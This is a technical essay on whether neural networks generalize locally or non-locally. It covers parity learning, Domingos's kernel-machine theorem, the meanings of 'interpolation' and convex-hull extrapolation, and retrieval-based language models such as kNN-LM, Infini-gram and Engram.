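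Undergraduate linear algebra is enough to solve the same problem. Each example gives one equation about which bits matter, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and about 2n examples are enough for n bits if all the answers are correct. For 100 bits, that means about 200 examples and a short calculation. A modest network could represent the answer if someone set its parameters by hand, so the obstacle is the training procedure.

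Networks can fail to learn parity even when it depends on every bit, so that they don't have to find which bits matter. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that a standard network with one hidden layer, trained by slightly noisy gradient descent, learns nothing meaningful about the parity of a long enough string. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) found that success can depend on the starting weights. Networks learned the parity of all the bits efficiently if each weight started at plus or minus the same value, but adding enough random variation to those weights prevented this.

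Parity therefore doesn't separate local methods from neural networks as cleanly as the cube suggests. Local methods with a fixed distance need an enormous number of examples, while a network may learn the rule, depending on the data and on how training starts. Even without training on parity examples, a language model that has learned mathematics from text may find the hidden bits by reasoning, as *The subset parity learning problem* points out.

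### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

Pedro Domingos's 2020 theorem seems to undermine the distinction between local and non-local generalization. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* concludes that deep networks effectively store their training examples and compare each new input with them. Domingos describes the parameters as a "superposition of the training examples" and doubts that deep learning discovers new representations of data.

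The derivation is short. Suppose gradient descent takes extremely small steps. Each training example xᵢ pushes the parameters in the direction that reduces its own error, and this push also changes the network's answer to a new input x. The size of the change depends on how far the same parameters affect both answers, which the tangent kernel measures:

Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ)

Here ∇f(x) lists how much the network's answer to x would change with each parameter at time t. If ℓᵢ(t) is the slope of the loss on example i at that time, the answer to x changes at the rate

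−Σᵢ ℓᵢ(t)·Kₜ(x, xᵢ)

Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final answer:

f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓᵢ(t)·Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

where f₀ is the network before training. Domingos defines the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) as the total of Kₜ over training. Dividing and multiplying each term by it gives f(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ), which looks like the formula for a kernel machine.

In Domingos's formula, aᵢ and b depend on the new input x, as he acknowledges, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed numbers. If they can vary with x, almost any function fits the formula. Even with a single stored example, setting a(x) to f(x)/K(x, x₁) reproduces any function f, provided the kernel is never zero.

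*Can neural networks extrapolate?* avoids this problem by stopping before the division. The weights then no longer depend on x, but the kernel changes throughout training. Strictly speaking, the network's rate of change at each moment is a kernel machine, but the finished network is not. According to *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022), it is still under discussion whether path kernels form a broader class of models than kernel machines.

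The formula also assumes tiny training steps. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* extends it to real steps, with an error bound proportional to the sum of their squared sizes. In one of its experiments, which uses 10,000 steps of size 0.01, that sum is 1, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee a small error. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) removes the error by using a different kernel for each step, which turns the network into a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) adds that this sum can reduce to a true kernel machine only if the untrained network gives the same output for every input.

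The theorem comes closest to supporting its title when a network does no feature learning. The tangent kernel then stays fixed during training, the weights don't depend on x, and the network is an ordinary kernel machine plus its starting function. But Lavie and colleagues report that practical networks often do learn features.

More importantly, a kernel machine doesn't have to be local. The straight line through the five Sacramento sales is also a kernel machine. Its kernel is s × s′ + 1, where s and s′ are house sizes in thousands of square feet. This kernel doesn't fall as houses get further apart in size, and it rates the 5,000-square-foot mansion as more "similar" to every stored sale than the 2,000-square-foot house is. The line prices the mansion at about $2 million, far above every stored price, even though its prediction is a weighted sum over the stored sales.

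Path kernels can also be non-local. Domingos notes that the peaks of a sine wave can all be close to one another under a path kernel, however far apart they are as inputs, and that this may help such machines learn highly variable functions. His theorem doesn't contradict the results on parity, because those results rule out kernels chosen before the problem is known, and a path kernel comes from training on the problem.

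*Can neural networks extrapolate?* tests Domingos's interpretation with a task closely related to parity. Given the outline of a shape, a network has to fill it in. A simple rule works for every shape: go along each row of pixels and switch between "outside" and "inside" at each crossing of the outline. A network trained on 10,000 shapes did this almost perfectly on similar ones, including some tricky cases. On a much more convoluted shape, its answer overlapped with the right one by only 51%, so it had evidently not learned the rule.

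Smaller networks sometimes generalized non-locally. One had to decide whether the middle of a row of 64 positions lay between two marks. After training on 1,024 examples, it answered all 2,016 possible cases correctly, even though ordinary distance is a poor guide to the answer. In another experiment, a network with a specially designed structure had to fill in rows of 128 positions. It trained on rows with 10 marks and was almost perfect on rows with 20. A slight change to the structure stopped it from learning the rule.

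*Can neural networks extrapolate?* takes the failures as evidence that networks only learn by similarity. But the theorem applies to any model trained in the way it assumes, including the network that solved the two-mark task completely, so the theorem can't explain why some networks learn the general rule and others don't.

### Generalization inside the similarity

*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) separates the stored examples from the similarity measure in an experiment with kernel machines trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. With 61 numbers, for example, 60 + 3 = 2. Each number has its own slot in the input, so the input doesn't show that 4 comes after 3.

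This causes the same problem as with parity. The closest neighbours of 3 + 5 are sums that share one of its numbers, such as 3 + 9 or 20 + 5. They all have different answers from 3 + 5, because changing only one number always changes the total.

The researchers used a recursive feature machine, a method that *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced. It repeats three steps:

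1. Fit a kernel machine to the training examples.
2. Measure which changes to the input affect its answers most, averaged over those examples.
3. Change the measure of similarity so that these directions count for more, and start again.

The machine fitted its training examples perfectly in every round, but for about eight rounds it got almost none of the other sums right. Within a few more rounds, its accuracy on them rose to 100%. It had no new examples and was a kernel machine throughout, so the improvement came entirely from the change in its similarity measure.

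The learned similarity had a regular structure that reflected the distances between numbers around a clock face. Ordinary kernel machines learned the arithmetic easily when the researchers gave them random features with the same kind of structure. Neural networks trained on these tasks also developed this structure. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) credits Mallinar and colleagues with proving that the learned features carry out a method of modular arithmetic that earlier work had found inside a neural network.

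The result covers only 61 × 61 = 3,721 possible sums, and the machine cannot represent a 62nd number, so it doesn't show that learned similarities generalize without limit. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of machine, finds that success also depends on which examples are in the training set.

Whether generalization is local depends on how similarity is measured. The trained model correctly answers sums whose nearest examples under the original distance all have different answers, but it may simply be comparing each sum with others that are similar under the distance it has learned. In the extreme case of parity, if two binary strings count as similar when their numbers of ones are both even or both odd, a nearest-neighbour program needs only two stored strings, one of each kind, to answer correctly for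 strings of any length. This program is a lookup system, but almost all of its information about parity is in the similarity measure.

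## What interpolation and extrapolation mean

A new case can be far from every stored example under one measure of similarity and very close to one under another, and a learner's answers depend on which measure it uses. This complicates the common complaint that neural networks "only interpolate", or fill in between examples they have seen, and can't extrapolate beyond them. People who say this mean at least four different things.

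### Four senses of "interpolation"

Exact-fit interpolation means reproducing the answer to every training example, so that the training error is zero.

Hull interpolation means answering for an input inside the convex hull of the training inputs. For points on a flat sheet, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In any number of dimensions, a point x is in the hull if it is a weighted average of the training inputs,

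x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ

where none of the weights λ is negative and they add up to 1.

Manifold interpolation means moving from one example to another along the manifold, the curved surface on which the data lie.

In the loose sense, a system interpolates if its output only recombines things that were in its training data.

The exact-fit sense concerns whether a learner fits its training data exactly. The hull and manifold senses concern where a new input lies, and the loose sense concerns the output. A system can therefore interpolate in one sense while extrapolating in another, as the examples of the house sales and the photographs of a chair on a turntable show.

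| Case | Exact fit | Hull | Manifold | Loose sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the nearest sale to price the 2,000-square-foot house | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying the nearest sale to price the 5,000-square-foot mansion | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Using the fitted straight line to price the mansion | No | No | No | Arguable |
| Copying the nearest photograph's angle for a new photograph of the chair | Yes | Almost certainly no | Yes | Yes |

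A weighted average of photographs taken from different angles is a blurred multiple exposure, so the new photograph, which is sharp, is outside the hull. But its angle lies between two angles in the collection, so it is between two examples on the manifold.

### What an exact fit leaves open

Copying the single nearest neighbour fits the training data exactly, and Cover and Hart's theorem shows that it can still do fairly well on new cases. However, statisticians used to treat an exact fit as a bad sign. *Predictive models from interpolation* (Hsu, 2019) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error will typically generalize poorly.

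An exact fit determines a method's answers only at the training inputs. For example, all four methods below exactly reproduce the training examples 1 → 1, 2 → 4 and 3 → 9.

| Method | Answer for 2.4 | Answer for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest example | 4 | 9 |
| Join the points with straight lines and extend the last one | 6 | 44 |
| Use y = x² | 5.76 | 100 |
| Use y = x² + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) | 5.42 | 604 |

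The answers are fairly close at 2.4, which is between two examples, but very far apart at 10. We can't tell which of these a system resembles just from knowing that it fits its training data exactly.

### The dispute over the convex hull

The hull of the five house sizes is the range from 1,776 to 2,085 square feet. The 2,000-square-foot house is inside it and the mansion is outside, which matches the ordinary idea of familiar and unfamiliar cases. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that this match does not hold for most real data. It concludes that above about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the hull of any training set of realistic size.

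A simple bound shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, each with 10,000 independent coordinates. To be inside the hull, a new point must at least lie within the observed range on every coordinate. On any one coordinate, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001 values, so it is the smallest or the largest with probability 2/1,001. The probability that this doesn't happen on any of the 10,000 coordinates is

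(999/1,001)^10,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹

or about two in a billion. Being inside the hull is a stricter condition, so it is even less likely.

More examples make a new point more likely to fall inside the hull, but the number needed grows exponentially with dimension. In a blog post also called *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Ruis (2021) reads from the simulations that, for data following a bell curve, an even chance of being in the hull takes about 10 examples in two dimensions and about 250 in seven. For points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that the chance goes to zero as d grows if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d examples, which is about 11 trillion at d = 100.

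The coordinates of real images aren't independent, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested standard image collections. In one test, they described each image with 512 numbers produced by a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they picked 10 of those numbers at random, about 90% of ImageNet's test images were inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. An image outside the hull on 30 of the numbers is also outside it on all 512.

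New points can fall outside the hull of the data even when the data has a low intrinsic dimension. The rim of a clock, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one, but the hull of its twelve hour marks is a polygon that leaves out every other point on the rim. Adding more marks brings the polygon closer to the rim, but the points between marks stay outside it. According to Balestriero and colleagues, interpolation depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, which can be very large for a curve that bends in many directions.

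Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, lies outside the convex hull of its training set. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while two training images were on average 4,838 units apart. Yousefzadeh calls this moderate extrapolation and distinguishes it from going beyond the scope of the training data, such as asking a network trained on shoes to classify tumours in liver scans.

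Extrapolation in the hull sense is therefore no great achievement. If someone adds 10,000 columns of random numbers to a table of 1,000 house sales, almost every new house requires extrapolation, although the pricing problem is the same. Nearest-neighbour methods also extrapolate in this sense whenever they classify a new MNIST digit, and Bengio and LeCun's results show that they can do so very accurately. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that being inside or outside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model generalizes.

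### Bonnasse-Gahot's reply

Whether a point is in the hull depends on the coordinates. If we describe points on the clock's rim by their angle, half past one lies between one and two. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) looks for such coordinates inside image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The last hidden layer of each network, just before the output, represented each image as 128 numbers. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network, called an autoencoder, to compress these into a few numbers and reconstruct the original 128. Eight numbers, and in some cases four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In these compressed coordinates, the vast majority of test images were inside the hull of the training images, so the networks were interpolating by Balestriero and colleagues' own definition.

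Yousefzadeh had found that every CIFAR-10 test image lay outside the hull of the training images in a 64-dimensional layer of another network, and had found no sign of a low-dimensional surface on which the task became interpolation. This is compatible with Bonnasse-Gahot's result, because the autoencoder can straighten out a curved surface, while Yousefzadeh used the layer's coordinates unchanged. Bonnasse-Gahot's result is also less surprising than it may seem, because a last hidden layer only has to keep ten classes apart and can discard most of the information in the image. In four dimensions, tens of thousands of training images will surround almost any new image of the same kind.

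Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether being inside the hull or being close to a training image better predicted a correct answer. The comparison was possible because, with images compressed to 16 numbers, only about half of the test images were inside the hull. Closeness was the better predictor. The networks tended to do well on images just outside the hull but close to a training example, and worse on images inside the hull but far from any example. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that such networks generalize locally, as Chollet had said.

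That seems right for these networks on these tasks, with some exceptions among the weakest networks. But the distances are between the networks' internal representations of the images, and training shaped those representations. A badly written digit may be far from the training examples because the network failed to recognize it, rather than the distance causing the failure. The test images also came from the training distribution, so the experiment can't show what happens far outside that distribution.

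### Chollet's appeal to the manifold

Chollet means manifold interpolation when he says deep learning interpolates. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* explains it with handwritten digits. The pixel-by-pixel average of two digits is usually not a digit. But a series of small changes can turn one digit into another, with every image along the way still looking like a digit or something close to it. The manifold is the surface that contains such paths. On Chollet's account, a network learns an approximation of this surface and handles a new digit by relating it to nearby examples on it. This works only if the training examples cover the surface densely.

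Interpolation can handle many new cases when the training data is dense. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, describe a face-recognition network trained on 200 million photographs of 8 million people, which can recognize people who weren't in its training data. They call this interpolation mindless but powerful, and suggest that brains rely on it too. They also expect the network to do worse on East Asian faces if its trainers leave such faces out, because the training data would no longer cover that part of the range of faces.

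This sense captures the worry about neural networks better than the convex-hull sense does, but it is only as precise as the description of the surface. In 2017, Chollet argued in the Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning* that a network can only map one manifold onto another. He concluded that a network could not learn to program however much data it had, but language models now write programs routinely.

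A defender of the argument could reasonably say that today's systems do more than a single pass through a network, since they write out intermediate steps and feed them back in. The defender could also say that programs turned out to lie on a learnable manifold, but then "it only interpolates on a manifold" no longer rules out much. The claim sets a testable limit only if someone specifies the manifold before seeing what the system can do.

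### The GPT-N argument

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a forum post from around the start of 2022, uses interpolation to argue that larger versions of GPT-3 would be less dangerous than many people feared. One heading states the hypothesis that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, "work by interpolation only". The summary makes the weaker claim that they appear to work "primarily" this way.

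The post argues that deep networks compress their data onto a lower-dimensional manifold and then interpolate between examples, much like a nearest-neighbour method. If so, they would have trouble finding theories that hold outside the range of the data. The post considers finding such theories essential to scientific progress and probably to dangerous AI. It borrows an example from Hasson and colleagues, in which a network is trained on points from a parabola. The post says the network will never discover that the trend is y = x², however much data or however many parameters it has.

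This is essentially right for a common type of network that receives only the number x as input. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, explains that such a network computes a function made of flat pieces joined together. With one input, the pieces are finitely many straight lines. Beyond the last bend, the network's output follows a straight line, so its error on the parabola grows without limit. More data from the same range make the curve more accurate within that range but don't prevent this growth.

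But the example leaves out that data from one range can't settle how a function continues outside it. The forum post *alignment as function fitting* makes this point. The earlier table illustrates it, since the three examples perfectly fit both y = x² and the formula that gives 604 at x = 10. Anyone who answers 100 is relying on a preference for simple formulas or on knowledge of where the numbers came from. Hasson and colleagues add that extrapolation works only if the rule still holds outside the sampled range, which it often doesn't in complicated systems.

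How well a network extrapolates also depends on the form of its input. If the designer gives the network x² as a second input, a straight-line rule fits the parabola exactly everywhere. A language model receives text, including text about squares and parabolas, and may be able to name the formula and apply it to a new number. The parabola example shows a limit of one way of fitting curves, and that limit may not apply to a transformer trained on language.

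The post also uses "interpolation" in two senses. It introduces the term through the "interpolation threshold", the point at which a growing network first fits its training data almost perfectly, and then says that interpolation works locally. The second claim doesn't follow from an exact fit, because the quadratic through three points on a parabola matches the whole parabola, including far from those points.

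### Exceptions and objections

*How I'm thinking about GPT-N* allows for one important exception, grokking, in which a network suddenly starts getting unseen cases right long after it has fitted its training examples. The post says this is probably rare. In one experiment it cites, researchers trained networks on Conway's Game of Life, in which a simple rule updates a grid of cells. The smallest network capable of representing the rule did not learn to predict even two steps ahead, despite more than a million training examples.

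The post's other reason is that infinitely many functions fit any data set, so training is unlikely to find the true one. A commenter replied that infinitely many functions also fit the training data and fail on the test data. Yet networks reliably learn functions that do well on both, so something about training must favour relatively simple functions. The reply is good for test data but not for inputs outside the training distribution.

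The same commenter called "neural nets just interpolate" a bad criticism. Taken literally, it is false, because networks are trained on far too few examples to fill the space of possible inputs. If the interpolation happens in some other space, especially one the network has learned, it isn't clear that this meaningfully limits the network.

In the loose sense, almost any piece of writing is interpolation if the category is broad enough. For example, the post calls GPT-2's continuation of Allen Ginsberg's lines about Moloch "quite impressive", but suggests seeing it as interpolation among "Moloch-like sentences".

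Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* shows a different problem with the loose sense. It describes a language model as an "interpolative" database of knowledge and small programs. If someone asks how to sort a list in Python and wants the answer in the style of a pirate, the model retrieves the facts and then the style. But the book also describes intelligence as extracting reusable abstractions from experience and recombining them to handle new situations, and it criticises standard deep-learning models because they can't do this on the fly. So recombination can't be a defect in itself. Someone who adds two numbers they have never seen is recombining ten digits and a rule for carrying. How general the result is depends on the parts and the rules for combining them.

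### Memorization and extrapolation are separate questions

Much of the argument about interpolation conflates two questions that Freeborn treats separately. The first is whether a system's success depends on the particular examples it was given. The second is whether that success continues outside the range of those examples.

For the memorization question, Freeborn uses a test based on compression. A hypothesis H captures a pattern in the data D only if

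L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(D) is the length of the data written out in full, L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. For a list of 1,000 numbers and their squares, "square the number" is a very short hypothesis that leaves no answer unexplained. A lookup table saves nothing, because it is as long as the list. A nearest-neighbour program that keeps every example also fails the test, however well it predicts.

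Freeborn notes that compression isn't enough. A network that recognizes cows by the grass behind them has learned a short rule that works on its training photographs but fails for a cow on a beach.

In one of Freeborn's examples, the two questions have different answers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network on even numbers to return whatever number it received. It gave correct answers for nearby even numbers that weren't in its training data, so it had done more than memorize, but it gave nonsensical answers for odd numbers.

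The example also shows how much "outside the range" depends on the coordinates. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so it is inside the hull. In binary, the training numbers all end in 0 because they are even, so 7, which ends in 1, is outside the hull.

A program can also extrapolate correctly without having learned a rule. Suppose a delivery company charges the same price for every parcel above 2 kilograms. A nearest-neighbour program with stored prices for parcels of up to 5 kilograms will give the right price for a 20-kilogram parcel by copying a stored one. One success outside the training range therefore doesn't show that a network has learned a rule, just as evidence that it has compressed its training data doesn't show that it can extrapolate.

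### Which sense marks off general learning

None of the four senses of interpolation separates general learning from lookup. A method that copies the nearest example and one that uses the correct formula can both fit the data exactly, and both can be right about points outside the convex hull. The loose sense covers nearly everything, including much of human thought. The manifold sense comes closest to separating the two, but a network that learns a better description of its inputs also changes which points lie between its examples.

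A more useful test is non-local generalization, with distance measured by a metric fixed before training. A network that learns parity can pass this test even if it interpolates within its own learned representation of the strings.

The test must also account for what the designer built in. A program that can only fit quadratics passes it on y = x² after three examples, because the designer has supplied everything except the three coefficients. A system that learns such a rule for itself has still shown non-local generalization on only one task. General intelligence requires it on many tasks, including ones that neither the system nor its designer has seen before.

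## What large lookup systems have achieved

Computer vision researchers tried large-scale lookup before language researchers did. In 2007, James Hays and Alexei Efros published a program that fills in missing regions of photographs by searching a collection for similar scenes and pasting in a piece that fits. With 10,000 photographs the results were discouraging, but with about two million they often looked real. In 2008, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and William Freeman described a collection of 80 million images, each shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Their program labelled a new image by a vote among its nearest neighbours and became more accurate as the collection grew. It recognised people, who appear in many of the images, about as well as some detectors built only for that purpose. Both programs used a measure of similarity chosen in advance, so the improvement came from the extra images alone.

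Researchers have since built much larger lookup systems for text, and some recent language models contain one.

### A language model with a store of examples

Khandelwal and colleagues combined a trained language model with a nearest-neighbour method and called the result kNN-LM. The network supplies the measure of similarity, and stored text supplies the answers. It works like this:

1. The trained network reads its training text once more. At every position, the program saves the 1,024 numbers with which the network describes the preceding text, together with the word that came next. A training text of 103 million tokens from Wikipedia gives 103 million stored pairs.
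2. To predict a word in a new text, the network describes the text so far in the same way.
3. The program looks for the 1,024 stored descriptions closest to the new one. To save time, it has already sorted the store into 4,096 clusters, and it searches only the 32 most promising.
4. Each neighbour gets a weight of e^(−d), where d is its squared distance from the new description. The program adds up the weights of neighbours that have the same next word and scales the totals to sum to 1. This gives the probabilities p_kNN.
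5. The program mixes these with the network's own probabilities:

p = λ·p_kNN + (1 − λ)·p_network

On the Wikipedia text, the best value of λ was 0.25, which gives the neighbours a quarter of the weight. One test passage about an early New Zealand rugby team stops after "a significant impact on the", and the next word is "development". The network alone gave this word a probability of 12.4%. The neighbours gave it 99.8%, because the training text contained a sentence about the "lasting impact" of the same team's captain. The mixture gives it about 34%. Other stored passages also ended in "impact on the" but were about other subjects and got almost no weight.

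Researchers usually measure such systems by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely words. Adding the store lowered the network's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12 without new text or further training.

Khandelwal and colleagues then tested whether storing more text could replace training on it.

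| Text the network trained on | Text in the store | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | None | 19.59 |
| 3 billion tokens | None | 15.17 |
| 100 million tokens | 3 billion tokens | 13.73 |

Storing the 3 billion tokens worked better than training on them, and perplexity was still falling when the store reached that size. The comparison favours storage somewhat, because the network had to fit what it learned into about 247 million parameters, while the store had an entry for every token.

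A store also couldn't fully make up for training on the wrong kind of text. A network trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books. Adding a store of books reduced this to 20.47, but a network trained on books reached 11.89 without a store.

Two controls show that storing the examples was not enough, and that the system also needed the network's measure of similarity to find the relevant ones. The first replaced the neighbours with an n-gram model, which counts what followed the last few words wherever exactly those words occurred. This improved perplexity by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 for kNN-LM on the same validation text. The second used a network trained until it predicted every word of its training text perfectly, so that it had memorized the text in its parameters. Mixing its predictions with those of the original network improved perplexity by just 0.1 points.

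### Where the gain came from

Oddly, a network can benefit from looking up text it has already trained on. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found that part of this gain has little to do with storage. A network of this type normally predicts from its final description of the text, while kNN-LM searches with a description from slightly earlier in the last layer, which contains somewhat different information.

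To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues removed the store and trained a second set of output parameters, with one list of numbers per word, to predict from the earlier description. Mixing these predictions with the model's original ones reduced perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35. The full store, which had about 5,000 times as many entries, reduced it to 19.10, so slightly more than half of the improvement didn't require looking anything up.

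The rest seemed to need a large store. Perplexity fell almost linearly as the researchers kept more of the roughly 150 million entries, and giving each word several sets of trainable parameters didn't close the gap. They repeated the test with a memorizing network and again found no benefit.

Perplexity was lower with the usual approximate search for neighbours (19.17) than with an exact one (19.74). Xu and colleagues suspect that small errors in the search stop the system from relying too heavily on examples the network has already fitted. If they are right, copying the closest case as faithfully as possible isn't the best way to use stored examples.

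### Exact matching over trillions of tokens

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) went back to exact matching, with far more text. The program finds the longest ending of the text so far that occurs anywhere in its collection, and counts which tokens came next there. If the last six tokens occur together somewhere but the last seven don't, it uses the six. Because it can always fall back on a shorter match, it can make a prediction for any text. In that respect it is a nearest-neighbour method with a fixed measure of similarity, the number of matching tokens at the end.

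The program counts phrases with an index of every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there, because a table of counts for phrases of every length would be far too large to build. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the index. The program finds the first and the last by repeatedly halving the range it has to search, and their positions give the count. The index takes 7 bytes per token. Liu and colleagues indexed collections totalling 5 trillion tokens, which at that rate would take about 35 terabytes. In the 1.4-trillion-token part, counting a phrase takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

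The accuracy test used a smaller collection of 360 billion tokens, excluding documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. The program gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a version that could use only the last four tokens. When the program found a match of at least 15 tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time.

The median match, however, was only six tokens long, which fits the counting argument against treating language models as exact lookup tables.

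The 47% also includes many easy tokens. The program could often finish a long word such as "hippopotamus", a common phrase, or a name that had already begun, but it was poor at producing the first token of a name, which often requires knowing a fact.

Exact matching still improved the predictions of much stronger models. With an index of 1.8 trillion tokens, it lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, from 4.65 to 3.95. Some of the gain may come from text that Llama 2 never saw in training. But exact matching also lowered the perplexity of GPT-J, an open model trained on the same collection that was indexed, from 6.51 to 5.85. Khandelwal and colleagues had gained almost nothing from a similar mixture with a collection more than 3,000 times smaller.

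However, Liu and colleagues warn that the combined system may be worse at writing. In early experiments, the matching program sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens, and the text then went off topic. An average such as perplexity can hide rare mistakes like these.

### Better predictions without better reasoning

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested whether the lower perplexity of kNN-LM makes a model better at other tasks. They added stores to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One store held 610 million tokens of news, Wikipedia articles and reviews, and the other held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each store lowered perplexity on text of its own kind and raised it on the other kind.

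The table gives some of their scores for Llama 3 8B, another model from Meta. Geng and colleagues class the first three tests as memory tasks, which a system can solve by matching patterns, and the others as reasoning tasks.

| Test | No store | General store | Mathematics store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews: positive or negative? | 79.1 | 80.5 | 79.4 |
| CommitmentBank: does one sentence imply another? | 64.3 | 71.4 | 66.1 |
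| RTE: does one sentence imply another? | 70.8 | 61.4 | 70.8 |
| Natural Questions: factual questions | 23.6 | 24.0 | 23.0 |
| HotpotQA: questions that combine several facts | 25.1 | 24.5 | 24.6 |
| ARC-Challenge: school science | 44.9 | 43.9 | 43.3 |
| GSM8K: arithmetic word problems | 45.7 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard: varied reasoning problems | 39.7 | 39.0 | 39.9 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that the stores help with memory tasks and hurt reasoning. The evidence that they help with memory tasks is weak. The CommitmentBank scores fit a test of only 56 questions, so the seven-point gain there would be four extra correct answers. On RTE, a similar task, the general store lowered the score by nine points. For Llama 2 7B, the mathematics textbooks produced the biggest gain in judging film reviews, and the researchers examined one such success and attributed it largely to coincidence.

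The losses on reasoning tasks are mostly small too. The largest was 3.5 points, for Llama 2 7B on ARC-Challenge. But the stores produced no general improvement in reasoning, even when mathematics problems were paired with a store of mathematics textbooks. They didn't improve the newer models' perplexity much either. Llama 3 8B's perplexity fell from 9.70 to 9.32 on Wikipedia text with the general store, and from 5.36 to 5.22 on mathematics with the mathematics store.

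Individual mistakes show more clearly than the averages how retrieval can lead to wrong answers. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone correctly answered Tesco. With the store, it answered Asda, because it retrieved a news story in which Asda was described as a "supermarket giant". Another question listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asked for the number of instruments. The model alone got 11. The store returned passages in which the next word was a number, including one about "strings of length 10", and the answer changed to 10. The network's measure of similarity had correctly matched the kind of word that should come next, but it couldn't pick out the right number because no stored passage contained a count of these instruments.

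The researchers also tested whether poor retrieval was the cause. They put the test questions and answers into the store and made sure the right answer was always among the neighbours.

| Test | Score with no store | Score with the right answer among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA: school science | 55.8 | 95.6 |
| Natural Questions | 23.6 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA | 25.1 | 49.9 |

Perplexity on the answers to Natural Questions fell from 113 to 9, but the score stayed below 50. Geng and colleagues take this as evidence of a limit on how far such systems can reason. That conclusion seems too strong, since better retrieval roughly doubled two of the scores and nearly solved the third test. Natural Questions also mainly tests facts, so a low score on it may not reflect poor reasoning.

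Some of the failures may come from the mixing formula. In the main experiments, the neighbours never had more than 30% of the weight. At 30%, even if the neighbours give the right word a probability of 100%, a wrong word still wins if the network rates it more than 43 percentage points above the right one. Giving the neighbours more weight doesn't solve this with an ordinary store, because the best weight the researchers found for OpenBookQA and HotpotQA using the general store was close to zero.

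They note that their stores were fairly small and that larger models might behave differently. Even so, their results are an example of a system's loss on text falling without any gain in reasoning, which critics of scaling claim can happen.

### Lookup tables inside language models

In kNN-LM, the neighbours affect only the final probabilities, so the network can't do any further work with what it retrieves. Several later designs put a lookup table inside the network and train the two together. The best documented is Engram, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) present in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. For each token, it does the following:

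1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. For each of these two phrases, eight hash functions choose one row each from a set of large tables. Unrelated phrases sometimes share a row, but they are unlikely to share all eight.
3. The network compares the contents of the 16 rows with its own description of the text so far, and computes a number between 0 and 1, called a gate. If the contents don't fit the context, the gate is close to 0.
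4. The network multiplies the contents by the gate and adds the result to its description of the text. The remaining layers continue from there.

This is exact lookup, apart from the shared rows and the ignored differences, because the program finds the rows using only the phrase itself, not similar phrases. But the rows contain parameters rather than recorded answers, and gradient descent trains these parameters along with the rest of the network.

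Cheng and colleagues compared three mixture-of-experts models, which have many small sub-networks and run only a few of them for each token. The first had 26.7 billion parameters. For the second, they removed 17 of the 72 selectable sub-networks in each layer and used the freed parameters for a lookup table of 5.7 billion parameters, which kept the total the same. The third had a table of 18.5 billion parameters, which brought its total to 39.5 billion. All three trained on the same 262 billion tokens and used 3.8 billion parameters per token.

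| Test | No table | 5.7-billion table | 18.5-billion table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA: trivia questions | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA: facts about people and things | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
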